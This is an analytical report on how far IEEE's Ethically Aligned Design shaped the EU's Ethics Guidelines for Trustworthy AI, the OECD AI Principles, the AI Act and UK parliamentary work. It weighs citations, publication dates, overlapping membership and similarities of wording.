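# The influence of IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design on OECD, EU and national AI policy

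## What is Ethically Aligned Design, and what would show that it influenced policy?

Ethically Aligned Design (EAD) is a set of ethical principles and recommendations for artificial intelligence and robotics. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, published it in three versions between December 2016 and March 2019. The P7000 series of technical standards grew out of the same programme. During those years the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) were also writing AI principles, and IEEE has long said that its work helped to shape them. That claim needs careful testing because dozens of bodies were publishing similar lists at the time, and some of the same people worked on more than one of them.

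### Who wrote it, and with what authority

IEEE has more than 420,000 members in over 160 countries. Its Standards Association maintains about 1,900 technical standards, the best known being the one behind Wi-Fi. Informal work on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems began in late 2015, according to Newman's *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017). The association announced the IEEE Global Initiative in April 2016 and invited anyone interested to join. Newman, a senior director at the association, wrote that the programme was started to get past both fear and uncritical admiration of the technology, and to show that attention to ethical values would help innovation.

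John C. Havens ran the Global Initiative as executive director, the roboticist Raja Chatila chaired it, and Kay Firth-Butterfield was vice chair. Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of the IEEE Standards Association, and Eileen Lach, a former IEEE general counsel, backed it within the organization. IEEE later called Lach's conviction a "strong catalyst" for the effort.

Volunteers wrote *Ethically Aligned Design* in committees divided by subject. Winfield (2016), who co-chaired the General Principles committee, described the process in a blog post also titled *Ethically Aligned Design*. The committees worked to a very demanding timetable and met mostly by phone, with one gathering in The Hague at the end of August 2016. Winfield doubted that the group would have finished without Havens's energy. Besides engineers, philosophers and lawyers, the committees included diplomats and people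 from the United Nations, the US State Department and the World Economic Forum. Winfield thought this essential because the work would need "influential advocates" to make a difference, so at least one leading author was thinking from the first year about how the text would reach governments.

EAD is a report written by volunteers and published under IEEE's name, not a standard. The Global Initiative belongs to Industry Connections, a Standards Association programme for collaborative work outside the formal standards process. The final version, *Ethically Aligned Design*, First Edition (2019), states that its views are those of the authors and not necessarily IEEE's official position. The Standards Association's Board of Governors endorsed the First Edition but offered it to businesses and governments "for consideration and guidance", so it is not binding.

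### Three versions, and how the principles grew

IEEE released version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* for public comment on 13 December 2016. Just over a hundred experts had contributed. Its eight sections covered topics including law, personal data, autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (future systems with very broad abilities). The General Principles were written as four questions, such as "How can we assure that AI/AS are accountable?", where AI/AS stood for artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. The recommendations were only "candidate recommendations" because the committees were still considering the options.

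Version 2 followed a year later. TechCentral.ie's *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers rethink AI* (2017) reported its release in the week of 15 December. According to an IEEE background note, the number of contributors had by then passed 250, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. The committees had added five sections and a fifth principle, well-being. Version 2 was still a draft for comment and drew more than three hundred pages of feedback, compared with two hundred for version 1.

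The First Edition has eight principles. The wording in the last column of the table is a close paraphrase.

| Principle | Version 1 (2016) | Version 2 (2017) | What the First Edition (2019) asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Systems respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights |
| Well-being | No | Yes | Creators treat increased human well-being as a primary criterion of success |
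| Data agency | No | No | People can access and securely share their data and keep control over their identity |
| Effectiveness | No | No | Creators and operators give evidence that a system works and fits its purpose |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | The basis of a particular decision is always discoverable |
| Accountability | Yes, as "responsibility" | Yes | Systems provide an unambiguous rationale for every decision |
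| Awareness of misuse | Yes, as "education and awareness" | Yes | Creators guard against all potential misuses and risks |
| Competence | No | No | Creators specify, and operators have, the skill needed for safe operation |

Between version 2 and the First Edition, IEEE added data agency, effectiveness and competence to its principles. It also dropped the word "candidate" from the recommendations after checking the chapters against one another and against its existing policy statements. IEEE says this review also considered its need to stay neutral in areas where it might later be active. The First Edition covers fewer contested subjects than version 2, since IEEE left out chapters on autonomous weapons, on general intelligence and superintelligence, and on extended reality for what it called timing reasons.

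### The P7000 projects

Alongside the text, the Global Initiative had a second job, which was to propose standards for IEEE to develop. A proposal that IEEE approves becomes a project with a working group, and the "P" in its number marks it as a project and not yet an approved standard. There were three such projects when version 1 appeared and fourteen by the First Edition. Four of them matter most for AI policy:

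- IEEE 7000 sets out a process for identifying and analysing ethical issues from the start of a system's design.
- IEEE 7001 deals with transparency, meaning ways for an autonomous system to make its decisions understandable, such as an event recorder in a self-driving car.
- IEEE 7003 gives developers steps for finding and removing unwanted bias in algorithms, including criteria for choosing validation data.
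- IEEE 7010 provides measures of how a system affects human well-being.

In the First Edition, IEEE credits the work on EAD with inspiring all fourteen standards projects. The project list at the back names an EAD committee as the inspiration for only eight of them, including P7000 (the methods committee), P7001 (the General Principles committee) and P7010 (the well-being committee). For the other six, including P7003, it gives only the IEEE society that supports the project. Those six may still be connected to EAD. *IEEE Working Group P7003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias*, a notice from the British research institute Horizon, introduces P7003 by way of the Global Initiative. But the evidence that a standard came from EAD is stronger for some projects than for others.

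### The policies in question, and the dates

The OECD is an economic organisation that had 36 mostly rich member countries in 2019. On 22 May that year, those members and six other countries backed its AI Principles, which contain five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. The AI Principles are not legally binding, though the OECD pointed out that its earlier Privacy Guidelines underlie many privacy laws.

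The High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) was a body of outside experts that the European Commission appointed in 2018. It wrote the voluntary Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which set seven requirements for AI systems.

The AI Act is the EU's binding law on AI, in force since August 2024. The Commission used the seven requirements as a starting point when it first planned the law's duties for "high-risk" systems. Technical standards are meant to give companies a practical way to show that they comply, and the P7000 series could play a part in this.

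The order of publication limits what EAD can have contributed to the two sets of principles:

- December 2017: IEEE publishes EAD version 2.
- September 2018: the OECD sets up the expert group that will scope its principles, as Simmons & Simmons' *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's briefing, records.
- 18 December 2018: the AI HLEG publishes its draft guidelines.
- 25 March 2019: IEEE publishes the First Edition.
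- 8 April 2019: the AI HLEG publishes its final guidelines.
- 22 May 2019: the OECD adopts its principles.

The First Edition came three months too late for the AI HLEG's draft. In fact the borrowing there runs the other way, since IEEE refers readers of the First Edition to that draft on the subject of trust. It then preceded the final guidelines by two weeks and the OECD's adoption by about eight. (Some IEEE slides from 2019 give 10 April as the launch date, which would put it after the final guidelines, but CSER's *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019), a notice from a Cambridge research centre whose staff had contributed, reported the launch on 25 March.)

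Version 2 is therefore the likelier source for both texts. It had been public for a year when the AI HLEG's draft appeared, and it stayed in circulation. As late as 28 June 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) described only versions 1 and 2 and the five principles of version 2, even though it called the Global Initiative the technical community's most prominent effort. However, anyone who sat on both an IEEE committee and a policy group could have shared unpublished First Edition drafts with the policy group, and footnotes would not show this.

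### What IEEE claims

In the First Edition, IEEE wrote that earlier versions had "informed collaborations on A/IS governance" with the United Nations, the European Commission, the OECD and many national and municipal governments, with "tangible and visible results". (A/IS, for autonomous and intelligent systems, is EAD's preferred term for AI.) In an endnote, IEEE also wrote that the AI HLEG's draft "explicitly mentions EAD as a major source of their inspiration", and credited EAD with "guiding policy creation" at the UN and the OECD.

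The claim has since grown slightly. *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI* (Pretz, 2019), an item in IEEE's magazine for members, added the European Parliament, UNESCO and UNICEF to the list of collaborators. *Trustworthy AI* (Neppel, 2022), a presentation by IEEE's senior director for European operations, put the versions of EAD on one slide with the OECD principles and the AI HLEG's guidelines, under a heading that begins "Influenced the human focused AI". The slide also includes the Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017, which appeared within weeks of EAD's version 1, so inclusion hardly proves that EAD influenced a document. More recently, IEEE Standards Association's *The IEEE Global Initiative 2.0 on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* described the programme's work as "increasingly integrated" into policy processes around the world.

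"Informed collaborations" is a modest claim and probably a safe one, because it requires only that IEEE people talked to officials and shared their report. "A major source of inspiration" and "guiding policy creation" are much stronger claims, and are the ones worth testing.

Other organisations make similar claims about their own influence. In *AI Artificial Intelligence OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019), CSISAC, which represents civil society at the OECD, says that civil society groups "played a key role" in the OECD principles. USCIB (2019), an American business association, announced on the same day that its members had "contributed directly". EISMD's *AI4People* presents that project's 2018 framework as the starting point for the AI HLEG. These accounts could all be partly true, but an organisation's own account, including IEEE's, is not good evidence of its influence.

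### What would count as evidence

Better evidence comes in four kinds, and they prove different things.

A direct citation shows that the drafters knew EAD and chose to acknowledge it. A footnote attached to a particular requirement also suggests that EAD had some bearing on that requirement, but an entry in a long list of earlier initiatives may mean only that somebody had surveyed the field.

EAD could also have influenced policy indirectly, through an intermediate document. AI4People, for example, condensed six earlier sets of principles, including EAD version 2, into five principles. If a policy's drafters relied on those five, there was a path from EAD to the policy. But this path is the weakest evidence of EAD's influence for the most widely shared principles, because where all six sets agreed on a point, the result would have been the same without EAD.

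Membership lists can show that someone was in a drafting group and so had the opportunity to influence its text. Chatila, for instance, chaired the Global Initiative and was a member of the AI HLEG. But experts often have several affiliations, and a professor who also works on an IEEE committee is not necessarily speaking for IEEE. The OECD's group had more than fifty members, by USCIB's count, and each had the same opportunity. Minutes, successive drafts or testimony from other participants would be needed to show what one member changed.

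The fourth kind is formal adoption, where a government or standards body takes over a text as its own or requires people to follow it. This evidence needs little inference, because the legal act names the text. It is much more likely to exist for the P7000 standards than for EAD, since regulators can adopt standards in the form they are written, which is mostly not true of lists of principles. A catalogue listing is not adoption, though it can look like it. EAD's entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, OECD's *Ethically Aligned Design*, carries a disclaimer that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed" by the OECD or its member countries. Similarly, an OECD analyst added IEEE 7000-2021, the finished version of P7000, to the OECD's repository of policy initiatives in July 2026 (OECD, 2026), which shows that the OECD knows of the standard.

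Similar wording is not among these four because it proves very little on its own. Desmond's *IEEE Initiative on Ethical Design Is Making Headway*, a trade-press interview with Havens from about 2020, reported a "close affinity" between IEEE's work and the OECD principles, based on shared values such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Havens estimated in the same interview that there were "maybe 80" AI principles documents. Many of these would show the same affinity.

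EAD and the policy texts also drew on common sources. EAD's first principle comes from human rights treaties that any government drafter would also have had to hand, and Winfield named a set of British principles for robotics as a "modest but influential predecessor". The European Commission, which had appointed the AI HLEG, also contributed to the OECD's work, so a phrase that appears in both the AI HLEG's and the OECD's texts could have passed between them without IEEE. The same word can also stand for different ideas. "Accountability" in the First Edition means that a system gives a clear rationale for its decisions, whereas the OECD principle makes the people and organisations behind a system answerable for how it functions.

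A resemblance would be stronger evidence of influence if it involved something peculiar to EAD. The term "autonomous and intelligent systems" would be a good marker, but the AI HLEG and the OECD both wrote about "AI". "Data agency" would also be a good marker, but it became a General Principle only in the First Edition, which was probably too late to influence either body. The remaining candidate is well-being, which version 2 had made a principle by 2017 and which also appears in the first of the OECD's five principles. But the OECD may have drawn on its own work, since it had been publishing an international index of well-being since 2011.

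## How did Ethically Aligned Design enter the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI?

EAD reached the guidelines by two routes. AI4People merged EAD's principles with five other lists, and the AI HLEG then borrowed the result. The borrowed principles bear on what the guidelines ask for, but little in them is recognisably IEEE's. IEEE's work on standards and certification came in separately and late. The AI HLEG credited IEEE by name for this work, but only in connection with the methods a company might use to meet the requirements.

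### Six lists become five principles

EISMD, a European institute, launched AI4People in February 2018 with a scientific committee of 12 under the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. The committee thought that another list of principles would be redundant, so it compared six that already existed:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference in January 2017
- the Montreal Declaration, which the University of Montreal sponsored, from November 2017
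- the General Principles of EAD version 2, from December 2017
- a statement of March 2018 by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission
- five principles from a House of Lords committee in the UK, from April 2018
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, academics and civil society groups.

The authors counted 47 principles in the six sets, five of them from EAD version 2. They grouped most of the 47 under four headings long used in medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, to cover the need to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them. Four of the five headings therefore came from medical ethics, and IEEE can have contributed only to the content under them.

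The authors discuss each heading in turn and cite the sets that support it, which makes it possible to see where they used EAD.

| AI4People principle | What the authors cite from EAD version 2 | Other sets they cite | Principle in the final guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Prioritising human well-being | All five | None |
| Non-maleficence | Privacy (as part of human rights); avoiding misuse | All five | Prevention of harm |
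| Autonomy | Nothing | Asilomar, Montreal, EGE, House of Lords | Respect for human autonomy |
| Justice | Nothing | All five | Fairness |
| Explicability | Transparency and accountability | Asilomar, EGE, House of Lords, Partnership on AI | Explicability |

Two of the four principles in the final guidelines, human autonomy and fairness, therefore come from headings under which the paper cites nothing from EAD. EAD's human rights principle arguably covers both, but the paper does not use it that way. Under the other headings, at least four other sets of principles supplied much the same material as EAD.

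### What the AI HLEG kept and what it dropped

EISMD's paper came out on 26 November 2018. Three weeks later, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted all five of the paper's principles in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) and wrote that AI4People had "proposed and justified" them. In footnote 6, the group listed the six sets of principles that AI4People had analysed, and EAD version 2 was third. The draft mentions IEEE nowhere else, except in one member's affiliation.

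IEEE's claim that EAD was "a major source" of inspiration for the draft rests on footnote 6. There, the group named EAD as one of six documents that AI4People had surveyed, and it nowhere called EAD a major source. The group said it liked the AI4People synthesis because convergence allowed it to recognise most of the principles that various groups had put forward. The footnote is therefore closer to a general acknowledgement of EAD than to evidence that the draft drew heavily on it.

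The AI HLEG also did not cite EAD on subjects where EAD offered more than its five principles. Version 2 had a chapter on autonomous weapons, but the group cited a European Parliament resolution of September 2018 when it discussed them. It used Ibo van de Poel's 2013 framework for turning values into design requirements, which is close to the subject of IEEE 7000. A group that relied heavily on EAD would probably have cited it in one of these passages, although drafters do not cite everything they have read.

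The final guidelines of April 2019 have a weaker link to Ethically Aligned Design (EAD). The AI HLEG removed beneficence, leaving four principles, and moved AI4People from the main text to footnote 24. It also cut the list of six sets of principles, which had included the reference to EAD version 2. The group based its four principles on the fundamental rights in the EU treaties, the EU Charter and international human rights law. The draft had started from the same rights and cited a 1997 Council of Europe convention on medicine as a precedent for deriving ethical principles from them.

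### Transparency and well-being, stage by stage

The best case for EAD's influence is transparency. Version 2 had separate principles on transparency and accountability, and AI4People merged the two ideas into explicability, which covers both "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?" EAD is the only one of the six sets of principles that AI4People cites for both ideas. It cites Asilomar for "transparency", the EGE for "accountability", the House of Lords for "intelligibility", and the Partnership on AI for the demand that systems be "understandable and interpretable". EAD may have made the pairing more obvious, but AI4People could have assembled it from Asilomar and the EGE alone.

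In its draft, the AI HLEG kept explicability, credited the term to AI4People and gave the principle the subtitle "Operate transparently". It also introduced a distinction between technological transparency, which meant that people with different levels of expertise could understand and audit a system, and business model transparency, which meant that they knew what its developers and operators intended. When the group turned its principles into ten practical requirements, it separated transparency and accountability again.

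Transparency and accountability both survived when the AI HLEG cut the ten requirements to seven. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, lists traceability, explainability and communication under transparency, and auditing, the reporting of harm, trade-offs and redress under accountability. EAD version 2 had used the same two terms, but IEEE divides the subject differently. In the First Edition, IEEE asks for the rationale for decisions under accountability, but in the AI HLEG's scheme this would come under explainability, which is part of transparency.

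Well-being, the more distinctive of EAD's principles, fared worse. Under beneficence, the AI4People paper quotes IEEE's call to "prioritize human well-being as an outcome in all system designs", next to similar wording from Montreal. The AI HLEG's draft likewise said that AI should improve "individual and collective wellbeing". According to Smuha, who coordinated the group's work at the Commission, beneficence then became one of its most disputed points, and members often did not split by sector (industry, academia or civil society). The group dropped the principle and then added a requirement on "societal and environmental wellbeing", which had not been among the draft's ten requirements. It covers sustainability, social impact and democracy, so it is closer to the EGE's principle of sustainability than to IEEE's idea of human well-being as the measure of a successful design.

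The draft's opening pages give human well-being as the goal of AI, which resembles the subtitle of version 2, *A Vision for Prioritizing Human Well-being with Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. But the group could have taken the phrase from the EU's founding treaty, which already names the well-being of its peoples among the Union's aims.

### Where the final guidelines name IEEE

Both direct mentions are in the section of the final guidelines on "non-technical methods", which lists ways other than engineering for an organisation to meet the seven requirements. Under "Standardisation", the AI HLEG gives the P7000 series as an example, alongside ISO standards. Under "Certification", it suggests that organisations could attest to the public that a system is transparent, accountable and fair, and in footnote 53 it names IEEE's initiative as an advocate of this.

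Neither was in the December 2018 draft, which gave ISO standards, the Fair Trade mark and a "Made in Europe" label as its examples under standardisation and had no passage on certification. IEEE was therefore added between then and March 2019, and the suggestion could have come by several routes. The AI HLEG had ended the draft's list of methods by asking the public for more, and Smuha reports that over 500 people commented during the six-week consultation. Representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting on 22 January, and the group's own members raised further points. IEEE could have commented in the consultation, and the chair of its initiative was a member of the group.

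The First Edition is an unlikely source for the Guidelines. The last of the nine meetings that Smuha lists before their adoption was on 18 and 19 March 2019, some days before IEEE published the First Edition.

These mentions are stronger evidence than footnote 6 because the AI HLEG itself attached IEEE's name to particular ideas, but they support a narrower conclusion. The draft described the group's list of methods as neither exhaustive nor mandatory, and a company could satisfy all seven requirements without consulting a P7000 document. IEEE was also not the only available source for certification. Two of the 20 recommendations in EISMD's paper call for it, one as a step to follow agreed measures of trustworthiness and the other through "trust-labels" for ethical AI. The group had that paper and still credited IEEE, which suggests that it saw IEEE as a leading voice on the subject.

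### The people in the room

The AI HLEG had 52 members from 28 countries. The draft's membership list places Raja Chatila under IEEE's ethics initiative first and Sorbonne University second. It gives no IEEE affiliation for anyone else, including the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, and the vice-chairs, Nozha Boujemaa and Barry O'Sullivan. However, the list gives at most three affiliations per person and would not normally show volunteer committee work. Virginia Dignum, listed under Umeå University, and Francesca Rossi, listed under IBM, also sat on the executive committee of the IEEE Global Initiative, according to their public biographies. Other members may have contributed to EAD without sitting on that committee.

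The known overlap with AI4People was slightly larger. Chatila, Dignum, Rossi and Floridi belonged to both the AI HLEG and AI4People's committee, according to the group's member list and the committee list in EISMD's paper. Josh Cowls, the committee's rapporteur, was not in the AI HLEG. Four of the paper's authors had been working inside the group since the summer, which probably explains how the paper could supply the framework for the draft when it was only three weeks old.

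Chatila, Dignum and Rossi each helped to lead the IEEE initiative, co-wrote the AI4People paper and joined the AI HLEG, which gave IEEE's ideas a good opportunity to be considered at each stage. They were the chair and two executive committee members of the programme that wrote EAD, so they were not outsiders when they helped AI4People choose it as one of six "reputable" sources. The AI4People paper lists no IEEE affiliation for any of them, so a reader would not learn of the connection from the list of authors.

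Three members out of 52 had limited power in the AI HLEG. Its rules called for adoption by consensus, which Smuha argues stopped any one group of stakeholders from imposing its views. Any member could have written a dissenting opinion, but none did. Consensus gives each member some power to hold out, but holding out works better for removing text than for adding it. A mention of the P7000 series would have been easy to add because it harmed no member's interests, but a new principle would have been harder, as the fight over beneficence suggests.

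The EGE was better placed than IEEE to influence the guidelines. One of its representatives attended the AI HLEG's meetings and presented its statement at the first of them, in June 2018. Smuha calls that statement the group's "first input" of a theoretical kind and writes that members continued to build on it. The EGE's nine principles also reached the draft indirectly, through AI4People's synthesis, which had surveyed them. Smuha's examples of earlier non-governmental work on AI ethics include Asilomar, the Partnership on AI, Montreal and AI4People, but not IEEE. These are only examples, and Smuha helped to run the process and is defending it, but a coordinator who remembered EAD as a major source would probably have included it.

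Smuha's account also helps explain why the group borrowed a framework and then moved away from it. The Commission allowed six months for the first draft, a schedule that members criticised, so a ready-made set of five principles must have been attractive. Smuha presents the decision to build on fundamental rights as an important step towards agreement, because it gave members from very different backgrounds something they already shared. During the consultation, many commenters objected that the draft blurred ethics and law, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. In response, the group set up a small legal task force to review the text, then redefined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and made clearer which duties already existed in law. These changes tied the guidelines more closely to EU law than to any outside list of principles.

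### From the guidelines to the AI Act

In June 2019, Smuha recounts, the AI HLEG recommended considering mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, which would turn parts of the guidelines into law. Companies and other organisations tested the guidelines' checklist until December 2019, and the group issued its final version in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The Commission then used the seven requirements as a starting point for the AI Act.

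Recital 27 of the Act recalls the 2019 guidelines and lists their seven principles, which it describes as non-binding. Recitals explain a law but do not create duties. The binding rules are in the Act's articles, including one on transparency for high-risk systems, and legislators negotiated them for three years after the Commission's 2021 proposal. EAD's transparency principle could have shaped that article only if its influence lasted through AI4People's merger, two versions of the guidelines, the Commission's proposal and the negotiations. Four other sets of principles in AI4People's merger already contained much the same requirement.

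## What did IEEE contribute to the OECD AI Principles and to national AI policies?

IEEE had a representative in the expert group that prepared the OECD AI Principles, and OECD staff summarised EAD in a book. But the final OECD text does not mention IEEE, and its wording shows no clear trace of EAD. Contact with national policymakers is well documented in the UK, where two leaders of the IEEE initiative gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2017, though it is hard to show what difference this made.

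### How the OECD wrote its principles

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group to scope a set of AI principles. The group, known as AIGO, met twice in Paris in autumn 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai in February. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the committee's government delegates then drew on the group's final document to develop a draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the result at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted it on 22 May.

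The committee approved its draft ten days before IEEE published the First Edition, which strengthens the case that version 2 was the likelier source.

The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre, had two people in the expert group. According to its *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), the experts made proposals, which the OECD reviewed and developed into principles. The other experts and then the governments therefore had to accept a suggestion from IEEE before it could become part of the principles.

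The Council updated the text's definition of an AI system in November 2023 and made broader changes in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI. The OECD now counts 47 adherents.

### IEEE's people in the expert group

The OECD's official list has 55 members. Of these, 31 belonged to the delegations of 23 countries, two came from the European Commission and 13 were invited experts. The other nine represented business (four), civil society (two), trade unions (two) and the internet's technical community (one). The technical community's representative was Konstantinos Karachalios, the head of IEEE's standards association and one of the Global Initiative's main backers.

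Two more people from IEEE helped without being members. Karen McCabe, its senior director for technology policy and international affairs, was one of nine additional contributors. Ali Hessami, whom the OECD lists as chair and technical editor of P7000, was one of eight contributors to the subgroups.

Hessami probably had little to do with the principles themselves. The subgroups named in the list dealt with "What is AI" and "AI system lifecycle", the stages a system goes through from design to operation. The OECD later published the group's work on both subjects in *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*. The OECD's definition and lifecycle are used more widely than most lists of principles, since the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use them in laws or guidance. Hessami may have had some effect on them, but the OECD Council has since rewritten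 the definition, and the subgroups also had help from two people at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), including the chair of its AI committee.

Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi connected IEEE to the AI HLEG, but IEEE sent other people to the OECD, and none of the three is on the list of members of AIGO, the OECD's expert group. The two people who served in both groups were Nozha Boujemaa, a vice-chair of the AI HLEG who co-moderated the OECD's lifecycle subgroup, and Robert Kroplewski, who represented Poland's digital minister. Neither list gives them an IEEE affiliation. The AI HLEG had published its draft four weeks before AIGO's third meeting, so the OECD's experts could take ideas directly from it.

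Several other participants had their own principles to promote. Marc Rotenberg ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had set up the coalition behind the Universal Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence of October 2018. Christina Colclough had written ten principles for UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions. Kentaro Kotsuki, a contributor, came from the Japanese ministry that had published draft AI guidelines in 2017.

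Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, was better placed to influence the principles than Karachalios or the other members, because he led both the expert group and the committee that turned its work into a draft. In an OECD event summary (2022), a Korean speaker claims "an important role" for the country on these grounds, much as IEEE does for itself.

### Where the OECD mentions EAD

Neither the OECD's 2019 Recommendation nor its 2024 revision names IEEE or EAD. The 2019 preamble cites nine of the OECD's own instruments and ministerial statements, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It mentions other efforts only generally, as "important work" in other governmental and non-governmental forums. The omission of IEEE is only weak evidence against its influence, because the OECD did not credit any other private set of principles either.

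EAD appears in *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a book the OECD published in 2019. Its chapter "AI policies and initiatives" gives the Global Initiative as the first example of a group working on principles for AI. The chapter lists EAD version 2 among about two dozen sources of guidelines and sets out EAD's five principles in a table. Only four other sets of principles have their own table: Japan's draft guidelines, the Asilomar principles, UNI Global Union's ten principles and those of the Information Technology Industry Council, a business association.

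OECD staff had read version 2 of EAD and thought it one of the more important documents in the field. They probably read it while the principles were still in preparation, because the chapter describes EAD's final version as "planned for early 2019". But they do not say that AIGO or the committee used it. They draw eleven common themes from the whole collection, including human rights, safety, transparency, accountability, skills and measurement. Most of these have a counterpart in the Recommendation, which suggests that the OECD was looking for common ground and that EAD was one source among many.

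The chapter does credit IEEE with contributing to one other text, the Asilomar principles. It says the conference drew them from discussions and documents produced by IEEE, academics and non-profit organisations. This makes IEEE's claim to have influenced Asilomar more credible than the dates alone suggest.

Later references to IEEE show only recognition. Its entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools, for instance, records no use cases. An OECD project on AI risk planned to map frameworks from IEEE, ISO, the US standards agency NIST, UNESCO and several European bodies against its own. The plan treats IEEE as an established standards organisation, which it was long before EAD.

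### Comparing the two sets of principles

The table compares the OECD's original five principles with EAD version 2. It also includes Japan's draft guidelines of July 2017, because a match with EAD is weaker evidence of IEEE's influence if another document that the OECD had matches equally well.

| OECD principle (2019) | Closest principle in EAD version 2 | Closest principles in Japan's 2017 draft |
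|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Prioritising well-being | None |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Human rights | Ethics; privacy |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Transparency |
| Robustness, security and safety | Awareness of misuse (in part) | Safety; security; controllability |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |

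EAD has some counterpart to all five OECD principles, and Japan's draft covers four. But Japan's draft is much closer to the OECD on robustness, security and safety, for which version 2 of EAD has no general principle. Japan had also presented a set of AI principles to the G7 in April 2016, the month IEEE announced its initiative and eight months before IEEE published version 1. The Japanese work therefore cannot have begun as a copy of EAD.

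In a larger comparison, *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of guidelines and found transparency in 73 of them, so most pairs of these documents would share at least that heading. The guidelines converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed over what these words meant and how to put them into practice. *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* points out that drafters writing for an international readership cannot rely on the laws and values of one jurisdiction. They often turn to higher-level principles instead, which is another reason for their texts to look alike.

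The OECD's accountability principle is closer to version 2 of Ethically Aligned Design than to the First Edition. Under version 2, as the OECD summarizes it, designers and operators should be "responsible and accountable", much as they should under the OECD principle. But Japan's draft also makes developers accountable to users and others.

Well-being is the one OECD principle that EAD covers and Japan's draft does not, but EAD and the OECD treat it differently. Version 2 of EAD asks designers to use measures of well-being because conventional measures of prosperity miss part of AI's effect on people. The OECD treats well-being as one of several benefits that AI should bring, alongside economic growth, less inequality and a protected environment. The internationally comparable indicators it asks governments to develop are for AI research, development and deployment. If the OECD took its well-being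 principle from EAD, it left out the measurement of well-being, which is the most distinctive part of EAD's version.

Under human-centred values, the original OECD text called for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination". The phrase is unusual, and the Universal Guidelines that Rotenberg's organisation had helped to produce seven months earlier contain a right to "human determination". In 2024 the Council replaced the phrase with "human agency and oversight", the name of the first of the AI HLEG's seven requirements. Neither match proves borrowing, but each involves distinctive wording and a plausible route of influence, which makes it better evidence than any similarity between the OECD text and EAD version 2.

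The 2024 revision also shows that texts can become more alike for unrelated reasons. The Council added a passage on intentional and unintentional misuse of AI, which EAD had covered in a principle since version 1. But the OECD said it revised the text because of developments in technology and policy, particularly generative AI, and by 2024 the risk that people might misuse chatbots was widely understood without EAD.

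IEEE may have influenced what the OECD asks of governments more than the values in its Principles. One recommendation tells governments to promote "multi-stakeholder, consensus-driven global technical standards". IEEE develops standards and likes to describe its own process in these terms. All three of its people in the OECD process also had jobs connected with standards or technology policy. The AI HLEG had likewise credited IEEE for standards and certification, not for ethical principles. But ISO had people in the subgroups too, and many companies and governments want common standards because they make trade easier. Without successive drafts, it is impossible to tell whether IEEE proposed the recommendation, improved it or only agreed with it.

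### The UK Parliament and IEEE's evidence

IEEE had a chance to influence British policy before the OECD's expert group or the AI HLEG existed. On 17 October 2017, Karachalios and Alan Winfield, who co-chaired EAD's General Principles committee and chaired the P7001 working group, gave evidence to an inquiry by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2017) records what they said.

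Karachalios offered to send the committee version 2 of EAD, then two months from publication, and described its chapters on transparency, accountability and law. He told members that they were responsible for regulation and engineers for self-regulation, and said IEEE's first ethics standard would make software engineers consider ethical questions while designing a system. Lord Clement-Jones, the chairman, accepted that IEEE and the Partnership on AI had produced principles that could be adopted, and wanted to know how to put them into practice. Winfield, answering a later question, said that standards "express, articulate and formalise" ethical principles. The committee thus heard the case for EAD and the P7000 series from people working on them.

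According to UnBias (2018), a British research project on algorithmic bias, its team member Ansgar Koene also submitted written evidence to the inquiry, based partly on work for P7003, the bias standard in the P7000 series.

The committee published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, in April 2018. The report included the five principles that AI4People later used as one of its six sources. On transparency, where Winfield had been most forceful, the committee chose a different word, "intelligibility". Winfield had argued that it should "always" be possible to find out why an AI made a particular decision, and acknowledged that this meant not using opaque methods such as deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI.

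Even a direct borrowing would not have made EAD government policy, because a Lords committee can only make recommendations. The government's main AI policy that month was a £950 million investment package for skills, AI adoption, data and infrastructure, according to the OECD's 2019 survey. Ministers also had another source for the ideas IEEE was promoting, an industry-led review for the government that in October 2017, the month of the hearing, had recommended a framework for transparent and accountable AI decisions.

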